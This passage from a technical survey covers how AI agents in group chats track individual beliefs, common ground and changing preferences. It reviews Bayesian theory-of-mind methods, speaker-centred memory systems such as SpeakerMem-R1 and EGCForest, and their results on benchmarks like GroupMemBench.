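Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, calculated how sure an observer should be about another person's belief. They showed people a puzzle in which a player walks through a maze, collecting keys from closed boxes to reach a gem. The player knows what is in each box, but the viewers don't. The viewers judged statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

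The researchers' program lists the possible combinations of the player's goal and the boxes' contents. It gives each combination $i$ a weight $w_i$ according to how well it explains the player's moves. The probability that the player believes a statement $\varphi$ is then the share of the total weight on combinations where the player would believe it:

$$P(B_{\text{player}}\,\varphi \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,[\varphi \text{ is true in } b_i]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

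Here $b_i$ is how strongly the player believes in combination $i$, and the bracket is 1 if $\varphi$ is true there and 0 if it isn't. A player who needs a blue key and walks past box 1 probably doesn't think it contains one, so combinations with a blue key in that box lose weight. Across 18 puzzles, the program's probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings of 100 people. A comparison that assumed the observer knew everything reached 0.64. Nobody can list every belief that might explain a group chat, but behavior is still evidence of what people believe, such as Ben skipping lunch whenever the team goes to Luigi's.

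Older dialogue systems had a more general method for updating such probabilities after each reply. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Objects and Their Relations*, write it as

$$b'(s) = P(s \mid o, a, b).$$

The symbol $s$ is one possible state of affairs, such as "Ben is free on Friday". The system's last action is $a$, perhaps the question "Does Friday work?", and $o$ is its possibly faulty reading of the reply. The old probabilities are $b$, and $b'(s)$ is the new probability of $s$. (In this equation, $a$ and $b$ no longer stand for Ana and Ben.)

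Suppose the agent starts at 50% and Ben answers, "Should be OK." Suppose also that he would say this 60% of the time if he were free and 20% of the time if he weren't, since people are polite. If his availability hasn't changed in the meantime, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\text{free}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.75.$$

The action belongs in the equation because the same reply to "Does Monday work?" would tell the agent almost nothing about Friday.

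Ultes and colleagues split the calculation so that each hotel or restaurant in a conversation has its own probabilities. They didn't do this for users, but the extension is straightforward. For each user $i$,

$$b'_i(s_i) = P(s_i \mid o, a, j, b_i),$$

where $s_i$ is a possible state of user $i$ and $j$ is the person who has just spoken. If Ana writes "I can't do Friday", the agent changes Ana's probabilities and leaves Ben's alone. Splitting also saves a great deal of space. If ten users each prefer one of five weekdays, there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, combined possibilities, but separate probabilities take up only 50 numbers.

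Separate probabilities can't express that Ben will come on whichever day Ana picks. Ultes and colleagues handled a similar case, in which a hotel and a restaurant must be in the same area, by giving the relation its own probabilities. The relation can then remain when the user changes the area, and "the same day as Ana" could be represented the same way.

Weekdays are easy to list, but most beliefs aren't. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, point out that new possible conclusions keep appearing and that updating all of them after every message would be expensive. Their system stores only the conclusions that some evidence has supported. Each has its own probability $p$, and the probabilities don't have to add up to 1. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports a conclusion, its probability becomes

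$$p' = \min\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr).$$

If the agent is 60% sure that Ben hates Luigi's and sees evidence of strength 0.5, it becomes 80% sure. Its confidence can't exceed 99%, so it never becomes completely certain.

The formula treats every piece of evidence as independent, which is risky in a group. If Caro says that Ben hates Luigi's and two colleagues repeat it, three pieces of evidence of strength 0.5 raise the probability to 87.5%, even though all three come from Caro. The agent can discount the repeats only if it has recorded who said what and where they heard it. Liao and colleagues did not design their system for several users, so it doesn't handle repeated claims like these.

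The numbers also depend on a language model judging how strong each piece of evidence is. *SoMBench*, a test of social reasoning from *ZenGen* (2026), includes questions where models must infer how certain a belief is. Twenty models averaged 46% on these, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 67%. A value such as "0.7" may therefore imply more precision than the model's judgment supports, which a coarse label such as "possible" would avoid.

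### What everyone accepts

A team also needs a record of what it has agreed on. Linguists use the term common ground for what the people in a conversation all accept and know that they all accept. If Ana and Ben each read the new launch date privately, they both believe it, but it isn't common ground because neither knows the other has read it.

If $p$ is in the common ground of two people, $a$ and $b$, then each believes $p$ ($B_a\,p$ and $B_b\,p$), each believes that the other believes it ($B_a B_b\,p$ and $B_b B_a\,p$), and so on to $B_a B_b B_a\,p$ and further levels. A single entry, "$p$ is in the common ground", replaces this infinite series.

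*Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme for recording speakers' beliefs in real telephone calls between friends and relatives. For each statement, annotators mark whether each speaker certainly believes it, possibly believes it, certainly denies it or expresses no belief. They then mark whether the statement has just entered the common ground, was already there, or has been rejected. In one call, speaker A asks, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?" (an easy life), and B answers, "No. Not really."

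| Statement | After | A's belief | B's belief | Common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is asking B about B's life | A's question | Certain | Certain | Added |
| B has had an easy life | A's question | Possible | Denied | Not yet settled |
| B has had an easy life | B's answer | Denied | Denied | Rejected |
| B has not had an easy life | B's answer | Certain | Certain | Added |

B knows the truth from the start, so the annotators mark B's denial at the time of the question. The statement remains unsettled because A doesn't know B's view yet, and B knows this. An agent that follows a conversation live can't read ahead to B's answer as the annotators could, so it should mark B's belief as unexpressed until B replies.

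The scheme keeps a separate common ground for each speaker, because people sometimes leave a conversation with different ideas of what they agreed on. It can also infer some nested beliefs without storing them. If A says that Mary is coming to dinner and B rejects the claim, A can conclude that B doesn't believe Mary is coming.

Markowska and colleagues tried several simple rules for deriving common ground from the speakers' beliefs. If either speaker denies a statement, the rules treat it as rejected by both. If one is certain of it and the other thinks it's possible, it enters the common ground only as a possibility. If either has expressed no belief about it, the common ground doesn't change.

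That last rule works for two people on the telephone, but in a channel of 18 people, one silent member would keep every decision out of the common ground. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser rule for groups of three who work out the weights of colored blocks with a balance scale. The system keeps separate lists of open questions, statements with some evidence, and accepted facts. In the paper's example, one participant says that the red and blue blocks look equal, and another answers, "yeah, I suppose". The system then moves the statement to the accepted facts, although nothing in the example shows what the third participant thinks.

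Counting silence as agreement lets a group make progress, and it may often be right. But the lists describe only the group, so the agent can't later tell from them whether the third participant ever agreed. In the lunch example, a list like this would show Luigi's as accepted and omit Ben's doubts. A shared agent therefore needs to track each person's beliefs as well as the common ground.

Assigning the labels is hard even for people. Agreement between annotators was 0.70 for the telephone calls and 0.50 for the blocks, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Markowska and colleagues also trained small language models to label beliefs, and the most accurate got 82% right. Always choosing "certain" would have done nearly as well, since about 80% of the labels in the test call were "certain". Many of the errors came from words such as "hope" and "think", for example when a model marked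 something a speaker only hoped for as certain. Current models would probably do better, but storing "I hope we launch on May 10" as a firm date would mislead the whole team.

### Why don't agents store every level?

Common ground covers nested beliefs only when people agree. To handle disagreements and misunderstandings too, an agent could in principle store every nested belief separately. With $n$ users, each statement has $n$ records of the form $B_i\,p$ and $n(n-1)$ of the form $B_i B_j\,p$, if we leave out people's beliefs about their own beliefs. Every further level multiplies the number by $n-1$, so level $k$ has

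$$n(n-1)^{k-1}$$

records. For GroupMemBench's largest group, with 18 people, this gives 18, then 306, then 5,202 records for a single statement. If each of a workplace's 30,000 messages contained one new statement, the second level alone would need more than 9 million records, almost all of them guesses.

Graded beliefs make the problem worse. Ben's confidence in the launch date is one number. To describe Ana's estimate of that number, the agent needs a probability for every value it could have, which is a curve. To describe what Caro thinks about Ana's estimate, the agent needs probabilities over curves. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) studies decision-makers who reason about one another in this way. It proves that beliefs nested two or more levels deep, in their general form, can't assign a probability to every possible lower-level belief, so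 a program has to limit how complex they can be.

Deep nesting also seems to have few uses. *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues*, a 1995 paper, argues that it helps only with equally deep reasoning, which nearly always involves practicing or detecting deception, and recommends a fixed limit on depth. That seems right for the deeper levels, but in the lunch example, politeness alone was enough to require a record of Ana's belief about Ben's preference.

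Most current systems represent only a few levels of nested belief (beliefs about other agents' beliefs). *SpatialToM* goes no further than what one other agent believes. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), each agent keeps notes on what every other agent knows, doesn't know and wants, and on what that other agent thinks about the note-keeper. *OmniToM* labels beliefs up to the third order.

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) describes SymbolicToM, a system that keeps a separate graph for each chain of people up to a chosen length. When something happens, it updates a chain's graph only if everyone in the chain witnessed the event. Suppose Ana moves the launch from May 3 to May 10 in a meeting with Caro while Ben is away. The system updates the graphs for Ana, for Caro, for what Ana thinks Caro believes and for what Caro thinks Ana believes. The graph for what Ana thinks Ben believes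 still has May 3, which is correct because Ana could see that Ben wasn't there.

*UserHarness* (2026) applies the same rule and adds a check that rejects any nested belief that depends on someone having seen an event they couldn't have seen. Most of its errors on a benchmark of nested beliefs are still on the deeper questions.

Agents can also wait to work out nested beliefs until a question calls for them. *BeliefNest* (2025), a simulator for agents that act in a shared environment, adds and removes layers of belief as needed. A chat agent could do something similar by recording who had access to each message, which takes at most 18 yes-or-no entries per message in the largest GroupMemBench workplace. If someone asks whether Ana thinks Ben is happy with Luigi's, the agent can see that Ana received Ben's "Fine." but not Caro's remark, and conclude that Ana probably thinks he is.

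This assumes that people read what they can open and believe what they read. *SpatialToM* separates what another agent has already seen from what it can see now, and a chat agent would need to separate messages a person has read from messages that are merely in a channel they belong to. It would also have to store nested beliefs that people state outright, such as Caro saying that Ana thinks Ben is unhappy, because it could not infer these from access records.

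### One profile for each pair of people

Honcho, a memory service for AI agents, has an optional feature that keeps a separate profile for each pair of observer and observed person, according to *Directional Representations* in its documentation. By default, the service builds one profile of each participant from everything that person has written in any conversation. According to Honcho, a profile contains summaries of conversations, a card with basic facts such as name and occupation, and conclusions that a model has drawn from the messages.

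An older page from Honcho shows why one profile per person may not be enough. Alice tells Bob that she had pancakes, eggs and bacon for breakfast. She later tells Charlie that she ate nothing and lied to Bob. If Bob's software asks what Alice ate, the answer from the default profile reveals that she lied. An optional feature gives Bob his own profile of Alice, built only from conversations he took part in, so the answer is pancakes, eggs and bacon.

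If $p$ means that Alice ate breakfast, the full situation is $\neg p$, $B_{\text{Bob}}\,p$ and $B_{\text{Alice}} B_{\text{Bob}}\,p$. Bob's profile of Alice resembles $B_{\text{Bob}}\,p$, but it summarizes the evidence available to Bob rather than his beliefs. The profile would be the same if Bob had noticed Alice's untouched plate and disbelieved her.

The current documentation also gives an example in which Bob tells Alice that he had pancakes, and Charlie later tells her that Bob is lying. Charlie's accusation goes into Alice's profile of Charlie, and her profile of Bob contains only what Bob said. This keeps gossip out of her profile of Bob. But a program that reads only that profile to find out what Alice has heard about Bob will miss the accusation, much as a store organized by speaker misses Nadia's remark about Rafe.

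When someone joins a conversation late, their profile isn't based on earlier messages, even if they scroll up and read those messages. To include them, developers have to add the person before anyone writes, or supply the history when asking a question.

According to Honcho, most applications don't need separate profiles for each pair. They are recommended for cases such as games, where a character should know only what it has witnessed, and for systems that must keep users' information apart. Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, turns on observation in both directions by default, but its standard setup has only a user and an AI, so it tracks only two directions. By contrast, a team of 18 would need 306 profiles of one person from another's point of view, on top of the 18 default ones.

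## Does a memory built around speakers do better?

A memory system built around speakers answers questions about a group better than systems that lose speakers' names. Its advantage over a plain search of labeled messages is smaller and depends on the model. The highest GroupMemBench scores in recent studies come from agents that can search the conversation several times before they answer, and some of these agents don't represent speakers in any special way.

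### Filing facts under the person they describe

Owolabi tested both experimental systems introduced earlier on SocialMemBench. Subject-Mem, which files each fact under its subject, uses the same database and search method as plain search over the original messages. The Social Memory Graph (SMG) follows links between people, such as who knows what about whom. GPT-4o mini extracted the facts and answered the questions.

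| What the model received | Attribution | Theory of mind | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over original messages | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.346 |
| Subject-Mem | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.321 |
| SMG | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.214 |
| The four existing memory systems | 0.25 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.120 to 0.178 |

Subject-Mem's attribution score is well above Graphiti's 0.46, the best of the four existing systems, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Subject-Mem files facts by whom they are about rather than who said them, but it probably still identifies speakers well because people in these chats mostly give their own views. If Hiro writes that a good photograph depends on intention, he is both speaker and subject, so the subject label also names the speaker. Remarks about someone else, like Nadia's about Rafe, would be a harder test.

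Owolabi credits the improvement to filing facts by speaker. But Subject-Mem differs from the existing systems in other ways, such as reading one message at a time and never merging or overwriting facts. Storing the same extracted facts under the speaker's name would show how much the filing itself contributes.

Subject-Mem did not clearly beat search over the original messages. On a subset of 15 groups, the two scored about the same when the model read only three results (0.27 for Subject-Mem, 0.25 for search), but search scored higher with ten (0.36 against 0.29). With better answering models, search led on GPT-4o and Subject-Mem led slightly on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

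SMG's result is more discouraging because it scored less than half as much as Subject-Mem on theory-of-mind questions, even though its links seem ideal for them and Subject-Mem has no such links. In the question about Priya's running, for example, a link can record that Fatima knows about the worry, but the evidence is in the wording of her reply. An answer with only the worry or only the evidence earned half credit, so SMG must have missed both on most questions.

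Owolabi concludes that having a place to store such knowledge is not enough. The results don't show whether GPT-4o mini failed to write the links, the search failed to find them, or the answering model failed to use them. Counting the correctly written links would help separate these explanations.

### How SpeakerMem-R1 takes notes

SpeakerMem-R1, which Zheng and colleagues presented in September 2026, keeps the labeled messages and adds structured notes. It first copies every message into a verbatim track with its speaker, time and channel. This step uses no language model, so it can't change anyone's words.

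A language model called the writer then reads the new messages in batches (25 at a time on GroupMemBench), along with a list of the participants and the current notes. It can add records, update existing ones or do nothing. Its records form the structured track, which has two kinds of personal record and two kinds of group record.

| Record | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A person's facts, views and habits | Ben avoids Friday shifts |
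| Profile | What others say or think about a person | Caro says that Ben hates Luigi's |
| Interaction | Group events, relations and decisions | The team will have Friday's lunch at Luigi's |
| Insight | Group habits and exceptions to them | The team usually eats together, but Dana doesn't |

The writer's instructions address several errors common in group memories. When one person announces a decision for everybody, the writer must file it under the group, not as that person's preference. It must also record habits that nobody states, such as always joking when asked about one's career, without guessing at a motive. This should help on SocialMemBench, where most of the planted facts come out indirectly.

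### How it finds an answer

If Dana asks, "What does everyone think of Luigi's?", a language model first turns the question into a search plan. The plan specifies the issue (Luigi's), the people whose records the system needs (everyone), and whether it needs only the current records or their history too. If Dana instead asks what Caro thinks of Ben, the plan selects Ben's records, because the writer files claims about Ben under his name.

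The system then searches the two tracks separately. It retrieves 40 messages from the verbatim track. A language model ranks them and can add neighboring messages before the system keeps the best ten. An optional check can trigger one more search with new keywords if the answer still seems missing. From the structured track, the system takes up to two records about each selected person and one that the person supplied.

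The answering model receives both sets of results. Its instructions are to keep people's views separate and not to replace someone's opinion with what the group decided. The instructions are inconsistent about people for whom the system found no record. When a question asks who never did something, the model must name the people with empty rows, yet the same prompt also cautions that an empty row doesn't mean the person did nothing. That caution is right, since Dana may have eaten at Luigi's many times without mentioning it in the chat.

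For a system built around speakers, SpeakerMem-R1 pays little attention to the asker. Zheng and colleagues define its search and its answer as

$$E_q = R(q; M), \qquad \text{answer} = A(q, E_q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $M$ the memory and $E_q$ the evidence that the search returns. Neither function takes the asker, $u_q$, and the published prompts have no field for the asker's name. Unless other software puts the name into the question, the system can't give Ana and Ben different answers to "When is my review?"

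### Training a small model as the writer

Using a large model to take notes on every batch of messages is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, which is small enough to run locally. It first learned to imitate records written by the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, along with some handwritten examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

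Much of the score depends on how closely the small model's records match the reference records. Two records can match only if they have the same owner, source and type, and sufficiently similar text. For each owner $p$ (a person, or the group as a whole), the score is

$$F_p = \frac{2 \times \text{total similarity of the matched pairs}}{|M_p| + |M_p^*|},$$

where $|M_p|$ is the number of records the small model has written about $p$ and $|M_p^*|$ is the number in the reference. Each record can match only one other, so both missing and superfluous records lower the score. The owners' scores are then combined as

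$$\Phi = 0.80 \times \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} F_p + 0.20 \times \min_{p \in P} F_p.$$

The average counts every owner equally, so Ben's two records matter as much as Ana's forty. But in a large group, the average can be high even when the notes on one quiet person are useless, so the minimum gives the worst-served person separate weight.

Suppose the scores are 0.9 for Ana, 0.9 for Caro, 0.9 for the group and 0.1 for Ben. The average is 0.7, but $\Phi$ is only 0.58. If all four scores were 0.7, $\Phi$ would be 0.70. As long as Ben has the lowest score, a small increase in it raises $\Phi$ by $1 + |P|/4$ times as much as the same increase in any other score. That is twice as much with four owners, and almost six times as much in a group of 18 people, which has 19 owners.

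The full reward for batch $t$ of $T$, counting from zero, is

$$r_t = 0.20\,V_t + 0.45\,S_t + P_t + 0.35 \times 0.95^{\,T-1-t}\,G.$$

$V_t$ measures whether the output is valid and free of repetition. $S_t$ consists of 80% $\Phi$ and 20% a score for linking updated records to the right older ones. $P_t$ is zero or negative and penalizes malformed or overlong output. $G$ measures how useful the notes turn out to be:

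$$G = \text{accuracy with both tracks} - \text{accuracy with the messages alone}.$$

Because of the subtraction, $G$ gives notes no credit for questions that the original messages already answer. It is noisy, though, because the researchers used at most four questions per conversation.

The small model processed each conversation eight times in a training round. For each batch, training compared the eight rewards and favored the attempts with above-average rewards.

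Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 57.4% to 68.2% on 305 questions about ten SocialMemBench groups that were not in the training data. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the writer, accuracy was 71.5%. Each figure is the average of three runs that differed very little, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is uncertain how far this would carry over to other groups, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that it would. They trained on only 15 conversations, ten of them from SocialMemBench, which was also the source of the test groups. The examples the small model learned to imitate contained 430 additions but only 20 updates, 17 of them handwritten, so it had little practice at recognizing that someone had changed their mind.

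### Does SpeakerMem-R1 beat simpler methods?

In the main tests, Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout their system, which scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, 69.2% on SocialMemBench and 61.9% on EverMemBench. They then repeated the tests with GPT-5.6-luna. In the table, "best alternative" means the highest-scoring search method or memory system among BM25, dense retrieval, Mem0, A-Mem and HippoRAG.

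| Benchmark and model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best alternative | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9% (47.0% without the extra search) | BM25, 44.6% | Too long |
| GroupMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 42.7% | BM25, 46.2% | Too long |
| SocialMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.9% (69.2% without the extra search) | A-Mem, 56.8% | 69.4% |
| SocialMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4% | HippoRAG, 61.3% | 71.3% |
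| EverMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9% (60.5% without the extra search) | BM25, 52.5% | Too long |
| EverMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0% | HippoRAG, 57.6% | Too long |

The headline figures use the better of two configurations for each benchmark. They include the optional extra search on GroupMemBench and EverMemBench but leave it out on SocialMemBench, where it reduced accuracy. A developer would have to choose a configuration before knowing the results. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the extra search on for all three benchmarks, SpeakerMem-R1 still leads the alternatives on each, but its lead on SocialMemBench shrinks from 12.4 points to 8.1.

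The choice of model matters more. With GPT-5.6-luna, BM25 keyword search answered 344 of GroupMemBench's 745 questions correctly and SpeakerMem-R1 answered 318. SpeakerMem-R1 got 21 more questions right about ambiguous terms, but BM25 got 24 more right about dates and durations and was better at recognizing when nobody had mentioned the answer. Both got 24 of the 49 first-person questions right, while with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SpeakerMem-R1 got 25 and BM25 got 23. GroupMemBench therefore provides no good evidence that SpeakerMem-R1's speaker-centered memory handles "my" and "we" better than BM25 does. A system that ignored the asker would probably have this problem.

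SocialMemBench provides better evidence for the design. With GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 answered 80% of theory-of-mind questions correctly, compared with 72% for the same model given the full conversation. Full context still scored higher overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full context was ahead by only 0.2 points, and SpeakerMem-R1 did better when answers could earn partial credit (0.71 against 0.59).

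In these reruns, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 77% of theory-of-mind questions right with the full conversation, whereas GPT-4o mini had scored only 0.31 in Owolabi's test. The grading differs, but the gap suggests that the older model caused much of the low score. Plain search is also no longer the strongest of the older methods on SocialMemBench. A-Mem and HippoRAG, which Owolabi didn't test, both scored about 56% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while dense retrieval scored 38%.

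In each test, SpeakerMem-R1 correctly answered only one or two of the 22 questions about what each member of a group thinks, even though it fetches records person by person, which seems well suited to such questions. The strict grading may be partly responsible, since no method got more than four right.

It is unclear which model wrote the memory behind the headline figures. Zheng and colleagues name the small Qwen model in their reproduction checklist, but when describing another experiment they say that the main experiments' memory did not use it. If it wasn't used, the headline figures don't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning. If it was, the SocialMemBench figure includes ten groups that the small model had trained on.

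### Which parts of the system help?

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of SpeakerMem-R1 to see how much each contributed.

| Version | GroupMemBench | SocialMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better full version | 47.9% | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| Without group records | 43.2% | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Without personal records | 41.1% | 63.7% | 54.9% |
| Without any structured records | 42.0% | 54.8% | 48.9% |
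| Without original messages | 33.2% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

Removing the original messages lowered scores the most on every benchmark. The notes also help, particularly on SocialMemBench, where many facts emerge only from repeated behavior. On GroupMemBench, however, group records without personal ones were no better than no structured records. With only the original messages, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 42.0% there, below BM25's 44.6%, so its message search seems weaker than keyword search on this benchmark.

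Part of the overall gain may come from having a language model choose among the retrieved messages, a step that has little to do with speakers and that the BM25 comparison lacked. On the 305 questions used to test the small writer, SpeakerMem-R1 scored about 59% when it took the ten messages that the search ranked highest, and 71.5% when it retrieved 40 messages and a language model chose the best ten. If the stored notes were otherwise equivalent, this selection added about 12 points, slightly more than reinforcement learning added for the small writer.

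SpeakerMem-R1 also uses more tokens than search. On GroupMemBench, it used about 27,000 tokens per question, including those used to build the memory. That is half as many as Mem0 used, but about 20 times as many as BM25 search.

### Do newer models change the comparison?

Several teams have run the same methods on GroupMemBench with different models. The table gives their overall accuracy in percent, starting with the original results from Yang and colleagues, which cover 715 questions. The other results cover 745.

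| Method | Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 | Cui and colleagues, GPT-5 | Lu and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max | Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 43.2 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 44.6 | 46.2 |
| Dense retrieval | 38.0 | 42.3 | 35.8 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| A-Mem | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.9 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Mem0 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 42.9 | 21.6 | 20.3 |
| The team's own system | None | 55.7 | 68.2 | 47.9 | 42.7 |

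BM25's scores differ by only four points across four models, which suggests that its accuracy depends more on which messages it finds than on which model reads them. Mem0's scores differ by more than 22 points, so a system that beats Mem0 in one study may not beat it in another. BM25 is the more reliable baseline, and SpeakerMem-R1 beats it by the smallest margin of the three new systems.

### Searching by person

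EGCForest, from Cui and colleagues, indexes original messages in separate trees for people, channels and project documents. Each person's tree has one branch for messages the person wrote and another for messages that mention them. Summaries at the higher levels help the search find the right part of the tree. The model that writes these summaries is instructed to separate what a person said from what others claimed about them.

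EGCForest's search function, which Cui and colleagues write as $R(q, u_q; K)$, takes the question $q$, the asker $u_q$ and the memory $K$. Before searching, EGCForest uses simple rules to identify the asker and any people, channels or documents mentioned in the question, which help it choose which trees to search. It answered 27 of the 49 first-person questions correctly, compared with 23 for BM25 in the same study. A lead of four questions is too small to establish that using the asker's identity helped. EGCForest's lead over BM25 was much larger on ambiguous terms, at 41% against 16%.

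The strongest evidence for organizing messages by person comes from Cui and colleagues' internal benchmark, which uses real chats among 39 people at a company. Adding the participants' trees to a version with only the channel trees raised accuracy on factual recall by 8.1 points. The complete system scored 53.3%, compared with 40.7% for the best search method, which combined BM25 with dense retrieval. The chats are not public, so outsiders can't check these results.

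### Searching more than once

Lu and colleagues' EGMemory can limit a search to particular participants, and it can search for up to ten rounds. When the researchers allowed only one round, accuracy on GroupMemBench fell from 68.2% to 60.3%, so repeated searching explains about a third of EGMemory's 22.7-point lead over BM25. They didn't test a version without speakers' names, so the contribution of speaker information is unknown.

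General-purpose agents pose a more serious challenge to speaker-centered memory. *EvoGroup* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that explore a group's history with tools for listing, reading and searching files. Its method, also called EvoGroup, starts with six basic tools. A language model then examines the agent's weaker attempts at practice questions and revises the agent's tools and instructions. The paper compares this method with memory systems and with two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

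On GroupMemBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex scored 76.5% and EvoGroup's basic version scored 74.1%. The best memory system in the comparison scored 42.7%, and SpeakerMem-R1 scored 47.9% with the same model in Zheng and colleagues' test. Revising EvoGroup through practice on EverMemBench didn't help here, as the revised version scored 71.1%. With GPT-5.5, which Xu and colleagues ran without its reasoning mode, the revised version scored 63.9% and the better of the two coding agents scored 55.4%. The size of the advantage depends on the model.

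Repeated searching is especially useful when the evidence is scattered. On EverMemBench's multi-hop questions, Codex and Claude Code answered 82% and 84% correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the same model given the full conversation answered 6% correctly. An agent that searches repeatedly can find who owned a task and then look up what that person did next, whereas a single search has to find both facts without knowing whose name to look for.

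These results weaken the case for complicated speaker records, but not the case for keeping speakers' names, because an agent can follow a person through the messages only if the messages identify that person. The agent's extra searches take time and model calls, which matters when a whole team is asking questions. A useful test would be to give the same agent an index organized by person and see whether it answers more accurately or needs fewer searches.

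Speech adds the problem of recognizing each person from one conversation to the next. *Beyond Dyadic Memory* (2026) describes VoxPolyMem, which identifies speakers as new recordings arrive and stores their interactions in a layered memory. Like SpeakerMem-R1, it uses reinforcement learning, but to train how it searches the memory rather than how it writes to it. The reward depends on how much useful evidence each round of searching adds. The work does not yet cover the more varied conditions of real spoken conversations.

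### Does remembering more make an agent more helpful?

Most of these tests use questions about the past, but people in a group chat often want the agent to do something. *One Assistant, Many Memories* tests both kinds of request, using 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats that included an AI assistant. In one chat, nine people are planning a trip, and a member asks the assistant to post a reminder about tickets and costs. A good reminder has to give the current departure date, include all nine travelers and account for one traveler's preference for a window seat.

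The best memory system in that study scored 0.62 on questions about the history, while the same model with full context scored 0.57. On requests for help, the memory system scored only 0.25 and full context scored 0.43. An agent that can correctly name the person who wanted the window seat may still leave that preference out of the reminder. The researchers improved the results by adding steps that connected related memories and turned remembered facts into explicit requirements for the reply.

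## What should be remembered when users disagree or change their minds?

For the trip reminder, the agent had to use the current departure date instead of any older one, but keep one traveler's preference for a window seat whatever the others preferred. It can't tell these cases apart by the age of a message, because a newer message from somebody else is no reason to discard an older one. A safer rule is to replace an old record only if the new one has the same holder and concerns the same issue, and the new speaker is allowed to speak for that holder. Otherwise, the agent should keep both records.

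### One disagreement in three kinds of memory

Suppose a team discusses how often it should receive progress reports.

- June 1: Ana asks for weekly reports.
- June 2: Ben asks for daily ones.
- June 3: The team settles on weekly reports, and Ben says he still disagrees.
- June 10: Ana says she has changed her mind and now wants daily reports.
- June 12: Caro says that Ben is now fine with weekly.

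The next day, Ana and Ben each ask the agent, "How often do I want reports?" Dana asks, "What did we decide?" The answers depend on how the agent's memory handled the five messages.

| Memory | Answer to Ana | Answer to Ben | What did we decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for report frequency, overwritten each time | Weekly | Weekly | Weekly |
| A list of extracted facts without names, with each new one appended | Weekly or daily | Weekly or daily | Weekly or daily |
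| Separate entries for each holder | Daily, though you wanted weekly until June 10 | You asked for daily, but Caro says you are now fine with weekly | Weekly, with Ben disagreeing |

The overwriting memory contains only "weekly" because Caro wrote last. That entry is wrong about Ana, presents Caro's claim about Ben as a fact, and matches the decision by luck. On June 11, the entry was "daily", which would have been right about Ana and Ben but wrong about the decision.

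The appending memory keeps every position but not who held it. If it also stored names and dates, a capable model could work out all three answers from the five records. But in a store with thousands of records, a search might find Ana's request from June 1 and miss her change of mind, and nothing in the old record would show that it was out of date.

In the memory organized by holder, Ana and Ben have both asked for daily reports, but the team's decision is still weekly. An agent that inferred the decision from the members' latest preferences would wrongly report that the team had switched to daily reports.

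### When may a new record replace an old one?

Each condition in the rule prevents a different error. Without the condition on the holder, Ben's June 2 request would replace Ana's. Without the condition on the issue, Ana's message about reports could replace her preference for morning meetings. Without the condition on the speaker, Caro could change Ben's preference on his behalf.

Let the old record $r$ have holder $h$ and issue $i$, and let the new record $r'$ have holder $h'$, issue $i'$ and speaker $s'$. If $A(h, i)$ is the set of people who may speak for $h$ about $i$, then

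$$r' \text{ may replace } r \ \text{ only if } \ h' = h, \quad i' = i \quad \text{and} \quad s' \in A(h, i).$$

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If Ana says that she wants her reports in the morning, she is adding a detail rather than changing her mind. If she mentions that she wanted monthly reports last year, the new message describes an old preference. A replaced record is no longer current, but the agent should normally keep it, because someone may ask what Ana used to want or why the team chose weekly reports.

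The hardest part for software will probably be deciding whether two records concern the same issue. For example, Ana might ask for daily reports during launch week only. A system that treated this as a new general preference would keep sending her daily reports after the launch.

### Preferences, decisions, facts and second-hand reports

For a personal preference, $A(h, i)$ normally contains only the holder, so Ana's switch to daily replaces only her own earlier preference. Her preference and Ben's can remain incompatible indefinitely. Finding a schedule that suits both is a separate task from remembering what each of them wants.

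For a group decision, the holder is the team. Who may speak for it depends on how the team works. A manager may decide, the members may vote, or someone may sum up the discussion without anyone objecting. In her June 10 message, Ana states what she herself wants, so the message doesn't change the team's decision. The record of that decision should include Ben's dissent. If Ben later accepts weekly reports, the agent can add that he now agrees, but it remains true that he disagreed on June 3.

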